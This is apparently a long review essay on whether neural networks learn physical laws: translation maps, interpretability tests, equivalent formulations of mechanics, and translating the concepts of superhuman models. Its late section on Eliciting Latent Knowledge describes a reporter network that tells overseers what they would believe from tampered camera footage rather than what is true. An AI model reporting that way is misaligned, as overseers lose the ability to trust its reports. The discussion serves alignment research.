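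Symmetries can play a similar role. A symmetry is a change, such as a shift or a rotation, that leaves a law looking the same, but an awkward choice of coordinates can hide it. Liu and Tegmark (2021), in *Machine-learning hidden symmetries*, trained a network to find coordinates that reveal it. One of their warm-up exercises was a disguised oscillator:

da/dt = (1 + a) ln(1 + b),  db/dt = −(1 + b) ln(1 + a).

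The method found the change of variables x = 2 ln(1 + a) and p = 2 ln(1 + b). In these variables, the equations become dx/dt = p and dp/dt = −x, which describe a steady rotation in the plane of x and p.

Their best-known example is a black hole that doesn't rotate. Its metric is a formula for the separation between two nearby events, given the differences in their coordinates. If the horizon is at r = 1 and light has speed 1, the metric for events separated only in time and in distance from the centre is

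ds² = (1 − 1/r)dt² − dr²/(1 − 1/r).

The second term divides dr² by 1 − 1/r, which amounts to multiplying it by 4/3 at r = 4 and by 11 at r = 1.1. At the horizon this factor becomes infinite, as if something drastic happened there. According to Liu and Tegmark, physicists needed 17 years to show that a different time coordinate reveals a hidden symmetry. Their program finds it as follows:

1. It computes the known metric at random points with r between 1.1 and 6.
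2. A network takes in r and t and outputs new coordinates r′ and t′. The angles can stay as they are, because the rotational symmetry is already visible.
3. Software differentiates the new coordinates and uses the standard transformation rule to rewrite the metric in terms of them.
4. The loss measures how much the spatial part of the rewritten metric varies from place to place, and training adjusts the network to reduce it.
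5. Once the loss is below 0.001, symbolic regression looks for a formula for the new coordinates.

The result leaves r alone and changes only the time:

t′ = t + 2√r + ln((√r − 1)/(√r + 1)).

We can check this by hand at r = 4, where the slope of the added function, √r/(r − 1), is ⅔. If two events there have the same t′ and differ by dr in distance, they differ by −⅔dr in t. The old metric then gives (¾ × 4/9 − 4/3)dr² = −dr². The factor of 4/3 has become 1, and the corresponding factor becomes 1 at every other distance too. Space is therefore flat at any one moment of the new time, and moving a shape from one place to another leaves its measurements unchanged.

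Even this symmetry doesn't fix the coordinates completely, because subtracting the function from t instead of adding it also makes space flat. Liu and Tegmark's version describes space flowing into the black hole, while the other describes it flowing out.

Liu and Tegmark applied the method to three versions of an expanding universe, and it found symmetry only in the one that is flat, empty spacetime written in different coordinates. The loss fell below 0.001 for that version and stayed above 0.001 for the other two.

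In the black-hole example, the network is the translation map and the physics was already known. To translate another network, we would replace the metric with the law for that network's latent variables. We would also have to list the candidate symmetries in advance, since the method can't find unknown ones.

### When the map contains the law

If the translation map can be as complicated as we like, it can do the physics itself. Imagine a network that only counts steps. Each half-second, it adds 1 to a number n. Now let the translation map be a lookup table of the motion of a spring of stiffness 4, released from x = 1:

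| Network's count n | Position in the table | Velocity in the table |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.540 | −1.683 |
| 2 | −0.416 | −1.819 |
| 3 | −0.990 | −0.282 |

The table passes the test for a conjugacy along this trajectory. It also passes an intervention test, because if we set the count to 2, the translated motion continues correctly from x = −0.416. But with another table, the same counter would translate into the motion of a planet or a bouncing ball.

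The counter n looks just like θ, the angle in the spring's polar coordinates, because both grow by 1 every half-second. Changing the spring's stiffness can tell them apart. If the network has learned a law for springs in polar form, quadrupling the stiffness makes θ grow twice as fast, and x = r cos θ still gives the position. A counter still adds 1 per step, so it needs a new table to map n to the position. The frequency is therefore in the network if it has learned the polar law, but in the map if it only counts steps.

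### The non-linear representation dilemma

Researchers have to translate an unfamiliar encoding when they test whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. In a standard task, the input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm for this task first stores whether the left pair matches. Replacing that stored value with the value from another input has a predictable effect on the algorithm's answer. Researchers make the corresponding swap inside the network and count how often its output agrees with the algorithm's. The network rarely stores the value in a single unit, so they first learn an invertible map of the activations, make the swap in the mapped variables, and then undo the map.

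Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map, such a test can succeed for any network and any algorithm that meet five assumptions:

- One could list the possible inputs one by one, as with text or digital images.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
- In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
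- The network has enough layers and units to accommodate the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

Because no two inputs have the same activations, the map can recover the input from its activations and compute the algorithm's stored value itself. After the swap, the inverse map can return activations that lead to the required output. The map therefore does the same job as the table that translated the counter.

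Unlike the theorem, the experiments also covered networks that couldn't solve the task. On the task with two pairs, flexible maps scored over 80 per cent on an untrained network. Sutter and colleagues also tested whether language models could name the recipient in sentences where one of two people gives something to the other. Nonlinear maps matched the proposed algorithm perfectly in untrained models. In a model with 410 million adjustable numbers, an eight-layer map scored nearly 100 per cent throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model.

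The dilemma is that linear maps can miss a nonlinear encoding, while unrestricted maps can find an algorithm that isn't there.

### Replies

One reply is that the theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting, and a map they learned failed on sentences with names that weren't in its training data. But their maps did work on new inputs of the same kind as the training inputs, so an ordinary held-out test isn't enough. The test inputs have to be of a different kind, like the spring with a new stiffness.

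Philosophers have faced a version of this problem for decades, because under a loose enough mapping almost any physical object implements almost any computation. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) reply that whether a system implements a computation always depends on which translations are allowed. In their example, a circuit compares the left pair, computes the final answer in a single step, and then copies that answer to its output. No component compares the right pair, but the translation can recover that comparison by checking whether the left-pair result equals the final answer. After this small, invertible change of variables, the circuit appears to compare each pair separately. For a network trained on the two-pair task, by contrast, rotating the activations was enough to reveal the separate comparisons.

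Some newer methods restrict the map from the start. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) fixes it in advance and reads selected activations directly. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) allows linear maps but limits their size so they can't amplify a weak signal.

Even a linear map can give a misleading translation. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of adding a unit to a language model that records whether a sentence's subject is a man or a woman. Nothing later in the model uses this unit, but a linear map can still combine it with the direction that makes verbs singular or plural. Swapping the combined variable between sentences then changes the verb, as if the model used gender to choose between "is" and "are". Similarly, if a network trained on orbits stored a planet's mass without using it,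 a linear map could make the mass appear to control the motion.

Sutter and colleagues found a less artificial case in a language model that adds two-digit numbers. Using a linear map, they seemed to locate the carried 1, and changing its value changed the tens digit as expected. But when they deleted the two directions that the map used, accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. This is strong evidence that the model didn't normally use those directions, but not proof, because other parts of the model might have compensated for the deletion.

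### Fixing the map first

These results suggest that researchers should choose the class of maps before they search, use the same map for every system and context, and count the map's complexity against the claim that the network learned the law. The linear map from u and w to position and velocity uses the same four numbers for every spring. For 100 springs, the counter needs 100 tables, or at least a formula with 100 frequencies.

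It isn't always obvious how to measure a map's complexity, but it can help to repeat the search on an untrained copy of the network. If the search succeeds equally well there, the success comes from the map and not from what the network learned. By this standard, the eight-layer maps provide no evidence about the language models. The linear maps provide better evidence, because their success depended on training.

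The class of maps can also be too narrow. No linear map turns r and θ into position and velocity, so a search limited to linear maps would reject a network that had the right law in polar form. Identifiability results can help to choose the class. If an experiment determines the latent variables up to an affine map, there is no reason to allow more flexible maps.

### Features of a weather model

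Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for large models, rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. This makes the map back to the activations linear, which is a fairly strict restriction. Researchers don't have to name the directions, called features, in advance. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, applied a sparse autoencoder to GraphCast, which Google DeepMind trained on 40 years of global weather. At each of 40,962 points on the globe, they replaced 512 activations from a middle layer with at most 32 active features out of 4,096.

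One feature tracked tropical cyclones in every major ocean basin. Its F1 score as a storm detector was 0.48, where 1 means no missed storms and no false alarms. The best single unit scored 0.01. Two other features followed the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which GraphCast neither receives nor predicts. MacMillan and Ouellette stress that this is only a correlation, and a feature that responded to cold polar air might show it too. Features from an untrained GraphCast also had daily and yearly cycles, so those cycles alone aren't evidence of learning.

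The researchers then changed the cyclone feature during forecasts of Hurricane Ida. Strengthening it produced a stronger storm and weakening it a weaker one. In a real hurricane, the inward force from the pressure difference roughly balances the outward forces from the curved motion and the Earth's rotation:

g dZ/dr = v²/r + fv.

The left side is the pressure force, where Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure. On the right, v is the wind speed around the eye, r is the distance from the eye, and f is a constant that depends on latitude. This is a demanding check because the speed is squared, so scaling wind and pressure by the same factor would break the balance. For example, at 50 kilometres from the eye and Ida's latitude, raising the wind by 25 per cent, from 40 to 50 metres per second, requires a pressure force about 54 per cent stronger.

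GraphCast's forecasts kept the balance under moderate changes to the feature. The largest increase, 50 per cent, produced a runaway storm that could not occur in a real atmosphere. These results are good evidence that the feature influences storms in a physically sensible way, though not that the feature itself encodes the balance. MacMillan and Ouellette acknowledge that later layers may have repaired the altered state.

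### Mixed results on fluid flow

*Sparse Probes and Murky Physics* (Rosenfeld and Sonnewald, 2026) applied the same method to Walrus, a network with 1.3 billion adjustable numbers trained on 19 kinds of physical simulation. The researchers used a simple test case, layers of fluid sliding past one another, and extracted 22,528 features from a middle layer of the network. They chose which features to examine by ranking them on how closely their total activation followed enstrophy, a measure of how much the fluid swirls.

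The best feature had a rank correlation of 0.85 with enstrophy. But about 10 per cent of all features passed the significance threshold of 0.30, so correlation with enstrophy was a poor way to pick the important ones. The researchers set the threshold by shuffling the enstrophy values in time. This probably made it too lenient, because any two quantities that drift steadily during a simulation will correlate more strongly than shuffled ones.

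Some features were active in the same regions early in two different simulations, but the resemblance soon faded. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald couldn't tell whether this came from Walrus, from studying only one layer or from the sparse autoencoder. The results also call for caution because enstrophy depends on the square of the swirl, and a network can determine such a quantity exactly without giving it a direction of its own, as with the energy of a spring whose state is stored as u and w. The study therefore leaves open whether Walrus has a coherent law in unfamiliar variables.

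### Checking a network against a known law

Chen, Parker and Arora (2026), in *LAWFUL*, start instead with a known law and translation maps fixed by physics. They study a transformer that predicts a radar echo from the positions of 53 markers on a walking person. By the Doppler law, a body part moving towards the radar at speed v shifts the frequency of the echo by 2v/λ, where λ is the radar's wavelength. With a wavelength of 5 centimetres, for example, a speed of 1 metre per second gives a shift of 40 cycles per second. Neither the speed nor the shift appears in the training data.

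One map computes the speed of each marker towards the radar from its positions. Another reduces the predicted echo to its average frequency shift. Chen and colleagues multiplied all the speeds by various factors and checked whether the average shift changed in proportion. Within the range of speeds that the radar can resolve, the score was 0.988 out of a possible 1. Sideways motion, which shouldn't affect the shift, had little effect. At speeds beyond the range the radar can resolve, the network's predictions departed from the law.

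The score compares the network's response with the network's own starting prediction, so a network that made every shift 50 per cent too large would score just as well. The test checks that the shift is proportional to speed, but not that the constant of proportionality is 2/λ. Checking the constant requires comparing the network's predictions with real radar data.

Chen and colleagues copied activations from runs with altered speeds into runs with the original speeds to see which components were responsible. Nine of the 18 components reproduced 91 per cent of the score, and the other nine barely responded. A linear probe recovered little about speed from any single attention head (R² of at most 0.21), but much more from the heads in this group together (0.76). Copying only the attention weights, which determine how much each moment in the recording counts, preserved most of the response.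 Chen and colleagues infer that the network computes speed by comparing positions at different moments, and that it adjusts the gap between those moments to how fast the person is moving.

This evidence is more convincing than a high probe score alone, because the researchers fixed the maps in advance and the interventions changed a physical quantity. But the Doppler law is a simple proportionality, and the method hasn't yet been tested on a nonlinear law. Researchers also can't use it to discover a law that nobody has written down, since they need the law to choose the maps and interventions.

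## Must a learned law be in a form people recognise?

In action-angle variables, the law for the spring of stiffness 4 is that the action I stays constant while the angle θ grows by 2 radians per second. Germany, Bakarji and Najem (2026), in *Discovery of Symbolic Hamiltonian Expressions with Buckingham-Symplectic Networks*, built a network called BuSyNet that predicts motion in this way. Layers of shears turn position and momentum into an action and an angle. The network then advances the angle, keeps the action fixed and runs the shears backwards to get the new position and momentum, all without using a force. Its long-range predictions for oscillators and orbiting bodies were more accurate than those of a Hamiltonian network or an ordinary SympNet.

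To decide whether a network like this has learned the law of the spring, some researchers would want a statement that people can read, some would accept any equivalent description, and some would look only at what the network can do.

### The case for a readable law

Besides using a law to make predictions, physicists state it to each other, work out what it implies in conditions nobody has measured, and extend it when it fails. Anyone who can read F = −kx can see how the force changes if the stiffness k quadruples. A list of a million network weights that gives the same predictions is very little help with these other tasks.

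In his lectures *The Character of Physical Law*, the physicist Richard Feynman tells a story about a Mayan astronomer who predicts eclipses by counting and subtracting numbers. A student suggests that the Moon and planets might be balls of rock going around, and the astronomer asks how accurately this idea predicts eclipses. The student hasn't developed it that far, so the astronomer tells him to drop it. If accuracy is all that matters, the astronomer is right, but then nobody ever learns what the Moon and planets are.

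Liu and colleagues argue that prediction is "necessary but not sufficient" for having a world model, since a curve-fitter can also predict well. They acknowledge that even their "Newtonian" orbit network falls short of a stated law. It doesn't output an equation, and they found force in it because they knew to look for it. They would like a second system to search the network's activations and write out any laws it finds.

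Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, think that searching a model for an explanation after training is too late, because interpretability researchers study the model, not the world, and cannot extract an explanation that training never produced. They cite mixed results from biology. Researchers have found features in protein models that represent binding sites, but attention patterns in single-cell models mostly reflected which genes are active together, not which genes control others.

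Their alternative is to build explanation into training. A "mechanistic world model" would keep a library of small rules and reuse them across systems, and training would favour a few rules that cover many cases. For instance, the rule that velocity changes position could apply to both a spring and a planet. This is a proposal, and one of their main pieces of evidence is the orbit experiment, whose failure has other possible explanations. But their argument doesn't depend on that experiment, because a loss that measures only prediction doesn't directly reward a network for organising what it learns in a form people can read.

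### The case for equivalence

Physics treats many choices of variables as conventions. A test that required a law to be stated in terms of forces would reject a network that had learned Hamilton's mechanics, even though that is an accepted formulation of the same physics. The action-angle description of a mass on a spring with stiffness 4 is also complete, because it gives the position as √I sin θ, and the force is therefore −4√I sin θ.

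A search for familiar variables can find ones the network was given rather than ones it learned. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* counts a world model as learned only if the simple kind of map that reads it from the network couldn't also read it directly from the input. BuSyNet receives position and momentum as inputs, so a linear probe could recover both before the network had computed anything. These are the recognisable variables in the network, and they are the least informative about what it has learned. The action is a quadratic function of the inputs, which no linear probe on them can compute.

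There is, however, a good objection unrelated to familiarity. Position and momentum are more convenient than action-angle variables for reasoning about pushes, even though the two descriptions agree about everything the spring does. If someone hits the mass at the moment of release and raises its momentum from 0 to 2, only the momentum changes in the usual variables. In action-angle variables, I rises from 1 to 2 and θ falls from 90 degrees to 45. Confining the immediate effect of a push to one variable is close to Curiel's reason for preferring Lagrangian mechanics. Posner and colleagues also want variables that confine a change to the part of the model it concerns.

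A more practical difficulty is that someone has to find the translation map. *Machine Learning of Nonlinear Waves* (2025) describes explicit action-angle maps as notoriously hard to construct for all but a few classical models. So even if holding an equivalent law counts as having learned the law, a network could hold one without anyone being able to confirm it. Allowing more complicated maps doesn't help, because with a complicated enough map, one can extract a law even from an untrained network.

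### The case for judging by use

Vafa and colleagues prefer not to examine the network's internals because, they point out, the internals of large models are hard to understand and may not reflect how a model behaves on new data.

They also make a positive argument, based on the no-free-lunch theorem. No learner extrapolates better than any other when results are averaged over every function that could have produced the data. A learner that does well from a few examples must therefore favour certain functions, and if it has learned mechanics, it should favour functions of the mechanical state. Scientists use theories similarly, to draw conclusions from very little data. A lookup table can pass a test of prediction, but it doesn't help a learner do a new task from a few examples.

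The choice of task can reintroduce human preferences. Suppose one network stores x and v, another stores I and θ, and both are fine-tuned on a few examples. The first should learn the force easily, because it is −4x, while the second has to learn −4√I sin θ. Energy should be easier for the second network, because it is 2I in that network's variables and ½v² + 2x² in the first's. A test that uses only forces therefore favours Newton's variables, even if it never examines the network's internals. A fairer test would include tasks that are easy in different formulations and compare the overall results.

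### Feynman on equivalent theories

In his Nobel lecture, *The Development of the Space-Time View of Quantum Electrodynamics*, Feynman (1965) argued that it matters which of two theories we have even if they make all the same predictions. He said they are "not psychologically identical" when a physicist tries to go beyond what is known, because each suggests different changes.

*The Character of Physical Law* illustrates this with three statements of Newton's gravity:

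- Every mass pulls on every other mass across empty space.
- Space has a potential, whose value at any point depends only on its values close by and the mass there, and objects accelerate in the direction in which it changes fastest.
- Of all the paths between two points in a given time, a planet takes the one with the least action.

All three formulations give the same orbits. Einstein later guessed that no signal, including gravity, can travel faster than light. In the formulation based on forces, the Sun pulls on the Earth instantly. Feynman calls that formulation hopelessly inadequate for the new theory, but the other two adapt neatly to it.

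Feynman's own work supplies another example. He and John Wheeler had written electrodynamics as an action in which two charges affect each other only when a light signal could connect them exactly. Feynman could change the theory by replacing "exactly" with "very nearly". With a tolerance of 10⁻¹³ centimetres, the delay between charges a centimetre apart changes by about one part in 10²⁶, which no classical experiment would notice. But a similar change in the quantum theory made the correction to the electron's mass finite, where it had been infinite. In the action the change affects a single function. In the Hamiltonian version, which needs extra field variables to keep track of the past, it would have been much harder to think of. (It wasn't a complete success, since the probabilities in the modified theory no longer added up to exactly one.)

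Humans will be the ones changing the theory, but the form they know best may not be the best starting point. The force law was the most familiar statement of gravity and the worst starting point for Einstein's theory. Feynman thought a good theorist knows six or seven formulations of the same physics, and he worried that if every student learned the fashionable one, they would all come up with the same kinds of hypotheses. By that reasoning, an unfamiliar formulation from a network could be more useful than another copy of a textbook one.

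The spring shows how this might work. Suppose it stiffens slightly when stretched, which adds 0.1x⁴ to its energy. Newton's equation becomes a = −4x − 0.4x³, and the new frequency isn't obvious from it. In action-angle variables, we can average the extra energy over one swing, which gives

H ≈ 2I + 0.0375I².

The frequency is the slope of H, which is 2 + 0.075I. For a swing of 1 metre, this gives 2.075 radians per second, close to the exact value of about 2.073. Action variables also made a much larger change easier to find. In early quantum theory, physicists allowed the action only certain evenly spaced values, a rule that would have been hard to guess from F = −kx.

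So stiffening is easier to handle in one set of variables and a push is easier in the other, and nobody knows in advance which kind of change a theory will need. Feynman's point does impose one condition on a network's formulation, which is that a physicist must be able to find the piece of the theory they want to change.

### Readable or familiar?

That condition concerns whether a law is readable, not whether it is familiar. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*. For them, interpretability concerns a model's structure and doesn't depend on knowing any physics, so Newton's law of gravity is equally interpretable with the wrong value of G. They compare interpretability to description length, the length of the shortest complete statement of the model. Explainability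 is the ability to connect the model with what scientists in the field already know.

One example is the formula astronomers use for the density of a halo of dark matter, the unseen material around a galaxy. It combines simple powers of the distance from the centre, with constants fitted to simulations. The formula is readable, because it is easy to see how each constant changes the curve, but it doesn't follow from any familiar principle, and nobody can explain why halos have this density profile.

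For the spring, 2I is shorter than ½p² + 2x², but far fewer people would recognise it. People need to be able to read a law to state, check and extend it, but it doesn't have to be familiar. Even Posner and colleagues' blueprint doesn't require human variables. The network learns the roles that its variables play, and nobody labels them "position" or "mass" beforehand.

The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, because description length depends on the vocabulary, and Gambhir and colleagues accept that users decide for themselves what they can interpret. Someone who has never seen action-angle variables will find 2I harder to read than the longer formula. But people can learn a new vocabulary, as they did with Hamilton's equations, which were once unfamiliar to everyone.

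Gambhir and colleagues also hold that a scientific discovery must be explainable, because a result with no connection to existing knowledge is only a list of numbers and fits. That seems too strong if the connection must be found before the result counts as a discovery. Astronomers rely on the halo formula though it is still unexplained, and a law from a network could also be useful before anyone explains it.

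### Credit, trust and learning

Much of the disagreement comes from people having different aims. Someone who says a network "has the law" may want to credit it with finding the law, rely on its predictions, or learn physics from it.

BuSyNet shows why a readable formula isn't enough for credit. The program prints a short expression for the energy, but the designers supplied most of what it needed. Before training the shears, they calculated the action of each trajectory from its definition and gave the network those values as targets. They also required the formula to have units of energy. An action is an energy multiplied by a time, and the only time one can construct from a mass m and a stiffness k is √(m/k), so the formula has to be

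H = constant × I√(k/m).

The units determine everything except the constant, which is 1. An earlier design goes further for this system. According to *Learning Symmetries of Classical Integrable Systems* (2019), the oscillator's action and angle are just a form of polar coordinates, so the trainable transformation is not needed.

Now imagine a network that arrives at I and θ without this help and prints no formula. The table applies each standard to it.

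| What the standard requires | Verdict | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Forces, or another familiar form | Fail | Only retraining in other variables |
| A readable law | Not yet | Someone extracts H = I√(k/m) |
| Equivalence to Newton's law | Pass | The map to x and p needs refitting for each spring |
| Success on new tasks | Pass on energy, perhaps fail on force | A different choice of tasks |

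Equivalence is the best of these standards for deciding whether a network has learned a law, provided the researchers fix the class of maps in advance. Whether someone recognises the variables depends on what they have studied, so it shouldn't affect that decision.

Trust in a network depends on whether there is something to check it against. Physicists often train a network as a fast substitute for a slow simulation, and Gambhir and colleagues think such a network needs little interpretability, since the simulation already contains the physics and can expose the network's errors. Without a simulation, a readable law helps a great deal because it shows where to expect trouble. Newton's law has r² in the denominator, so a reader knows to be careful when r is close to zero. Similarly, the action-angle map shows that θ is undefined at the centre, which tests on swinging masses would never reveal.

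People can learn a law from the network only if they can read it, so equivalence and success on new tasks aren't enough. We don't need to read the network's law for a spring, because we already have Newton's version. But if nobody knows a system's law, there is no human formulation to compare with the network's, and nobody can run Vafa and colleagues' test until someone has proposed what the states are. A readable statement of the law would then be the most useful thing to have, and it would almost certainly be unfamiliar.

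## What can physics teach about translating the concepts of superhuman models?

If a model predicts something better than any human theory, people will still want answers in their own terms, but the model's variables may not match those terms. AI safety researchers have worried about this for years, and they could practise on examples from physics where they already know the correct translation.

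### When the old terms disappear

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), de Blanc imagines a machine whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it computes from the motion of atoms. The machine then replaces its classical physics with quantum physics, where atoms aren't clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. Its goal no longer refers to anything in its model of the world. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of states and things a model uses to describe the world.

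His remedy is to map the new states to the old ones and give each new state the value that the old goal assigns to its translation. The test for the map resembles the test for a conjugacy. Each model should predict the other's next state when combined with the map, and both models should predict the same sensor readings.

De Blanc tried this on a machine whose goal was to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The machine's original model of the corridor had four positions, and its corrected model had five. The best map from ten searches matched each end of the old corridor to the same end of the new one, and split the new middle position about equally between the two old inner positions, so the translated goal was still to stand at the right-hand end.

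That was an easy case, because the machine's sensors detect the ends. If the goal had been to stand one step from the left end, the same map would give the new middle position about half the full value. Neither model shows whether anyone would want that. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large models.

### A reporter that copies human beliefs

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond. A learned network, the predictor, predicts the camera footage that an action would lead to, and the system chooses actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some actions might produce good footage while a thief takes the diamond. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor may have to compute that someone has tampered with the camera. Christiano and colleagues want to train a second network, the reporter, to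 answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using the predictor's internal variables.

People can supply reliable training answers only for situations they understand, so two kinds of reporter would fit those answers equally well. A direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human terms, while a human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the footage. The two give different answers only when the footage would fool a person, which is when people most need the reporter.

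Preferring the simpler reporter doesn't reliably solve this. The human simulator only has to model a person, so its size is fixed. The direct translator may have to grow with the predictor, for example if it has to find people in a description in terms of atoms or fields, and could eventually become more complicated than the human simulator. Another idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample, a reporter that uses the internal state as a random seed to choose among the possibilities a person would consider consistent with the footage.

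### A formulation nobody has seen

Some formulations of physical laws translate into each other exactly, so researchers don't have to judge a proposed translation by whether it seems right. They can also check invariants, such as the period of a motion, before they have any translation. And one team can hide a formulation for another team to recover.

Physicists would recognise the standard formulations, so a fair test needs a new one. Shears can supply as many as we like. For the spring of stiffness 4 and mass 1, define

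P = p + x²,  Q = x − P².

Q and P are canonical coordinates, because each step is a shear. The translation back is x = Q + P² and p = P − x², and the Hamiltonian becomes

H = ½(P − (Q + P²)²)² + 2(Q + P²)².

When multiplied out, this expression contains P to the eighth power, and few people would recognise that it describes a spring. At the moment of release, Q is 0 and P is 1. Half a second later, Q is −1.395 and P is −1.391, which translate to x = 0.540 and p = −1.683 in the familiar variables.

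An experiment could use these variables as follows:

1. The first team simulates videos of springs with different stiffnesses. In some clips the picture freezes for a while and then goes live again.
2. They train a network to predict the rest of each clip from its first second and the times of any freeze. An extra loss term makes two of its latent variables equal Q and P. The team keeps the formulas secret.
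3. The second team receives the network, along with the true position of the mass in live clips only. Before starting, they declare which class of translation maps they will use.
4. They submit a map and a reporter for the position. The first team tests both on frozen clips, on new stiffnesses and after changing Q and P inside the network.

The picture has to start updating again after a freeze, because otherwise the network could stop tracking the mass during it without any penalty. Some of the networks should also be decoys that contain no law, such as the step counter described earlier, to catch a method that finds a law in every network.

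Suppose the picture freezes at the moment of release, showing the mass at x = 1. After π/2 seconds the mass is really at −1. A direct translator outputs −1, and a reporter that reads the position off the picture outputs 1. The first team knows from the simulation which answer is right. They can add more shears, which make the direct translation longer but leave the picture just as easy to read. If training switches from one kind of reporter to the other at some number of shears, the team could use that number to judge how serious the complexity problem is, at least for springs.

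Without knowing the position, the second team can check that the spring's path in Q and P repeats every 3.14 seconds and encloses an area of 2π. But matching these invariants doesn't prove that a translation is correct. If the team took the correct translation and moved every translated state half a second forward along its trajectory, the result would still pass the test for a conjugacy and preserve energy, areas and periods, but it would always give the position that the mass will have half a second later. Only the live clips can rule out this shifted translation. A translation of a superhuman model could likewise pass every structural test and still attach human words to the wrong things.

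### Do different learners arrive at the same concepts?

Translation would be easier if capable learners tended to form the same concepts. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from text and others from images. Their main test used 1,024 pictures with captions. For each captioned picture, they found the ten pictures closest to it in an image network's activations and the ten captions closest to its caption in a language model's activations. They then counted how many of the ten pictures had their own captions among the ten captions. The overlap was greater for more capable language models.

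In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found an overlap of 0.135 on the original 1,024 pairs but only 0.008 when the neighbours came from a pool of 15 million. In a small collection, the closest match to a car may simply be another car. In a large one, the image network's closest match may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's may be a caption about the same make. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the networks share broad categories but not fine detail.

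Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that similarity scores can rise just because networks are wider or because researchers pick the best match among more layers. When they corrected for this by comparing each score with scores for shuffled pairs, the growth in overall geometric similarity largely disappeared, but the similarity between networks' sets of close neighbours remained. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, argue that the shared structure isn't only local. For each network, they linked all the samples into a tree with the shortest total length. The trees became more similar as the networks became more capable, although the distances between samples matched much less closely.

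*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) weakens several of these conclusions. About 88 per cent of the links that two trees shared joined a sample to its nearest neighbour, so the tree mostly repeats the local measure. The drop that Koepke and colleagues found occurs at least partly because ten neighbours cover a smaller region in a larger collection. The correction for shuffled pairs can also remove a real trend when applied to the best match among many layers. Shi and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows whether overall geometry converges.

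Even a perfect translation can fail a test based on nearest neighbours, because changing the units can change which states are closest without changing the physical law. For example, a mass on a spring can be at rest in the centre, displaced by 0.5 metres and not moving, or at the centre and moving at 0.8 metres per second. If we plot position in metres and velocity in metres per second, the displaced state is closer to the rest state. If we plot position in half-metres and keep the same units for velocity, the displaced state's distance from rest becomes 1, so the moving state is closer.

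High similarity can mislead too. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity scores can't establish what a representation is about. Two networks could agree perfectly on a variable that is active for both real diamonds and convincing fakes. The agreement among MASS networks had a related weakness, since it mostly reflected their correct predictions.

The evidence closest to physics comes from *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. The better a model predicted the energies of materials, the more its activations resembled those of the best model. Training data shaped the resemblance more than architecture did, so some of the convergence may come from shared data. On structures unlike those in training, nearly all the models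 collapsed onto representations that contained little information and were similar because the same distinctions were missing from them.

### When a translation must exist

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, look for conditions that guarantee a translation. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may use different latent variables. Each agent's latent has to satisfy *mediation*, which means that once we know the latent, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses, if and only if hers also satisfies *redundancy*, which means that we can work it out from either observation alone.

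In the proof, Bob's latent must contain anything that both observations reveal, because it accounts for everything that connects them. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, so Alice's latent must be a function of each observation alone. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets both conditions a natural latent. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is an example, because any sizeable region reveals it and distant regions are nearly independent once the temperature is known. The theorem also allows for small errors in the conditions.

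For the spring, let X₁ be the position and velocity at one moment, and X₂ the position and velocity at a later moment. The time between them is random and unknown, and the second moment is equally likely to fall at any point of the swing. Each observation gives the energy, ½v² + 2x². Once we know the energy, the first observation doesn't help predict where in its swing the mass will be at the second. Energy is therefore a natural latent, and someone who used the action I instead would have the same information, because I is half the energy. The position at the first moment isn't a natural latent, because the second observation doesn't reveal it. But if Alice and Bob know the exact time between the observations, either observation determines the other, and the whole state becomes a natural latent.

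The theorem's guarantee is weakest where the diamond's owner needs it. It covers only observations on which the model and people agree, and a superhuman model predicts some things better than people do. A theft that leaves no trace in what people can see also fails the redundancy condition. And the theorem doesn't limit how complicated the translation can be, so people may be unable to find it even if it exists.

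### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Chess provides a test with a superhuman model. AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, still found many human chess concepts in its activations. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts that people lack.

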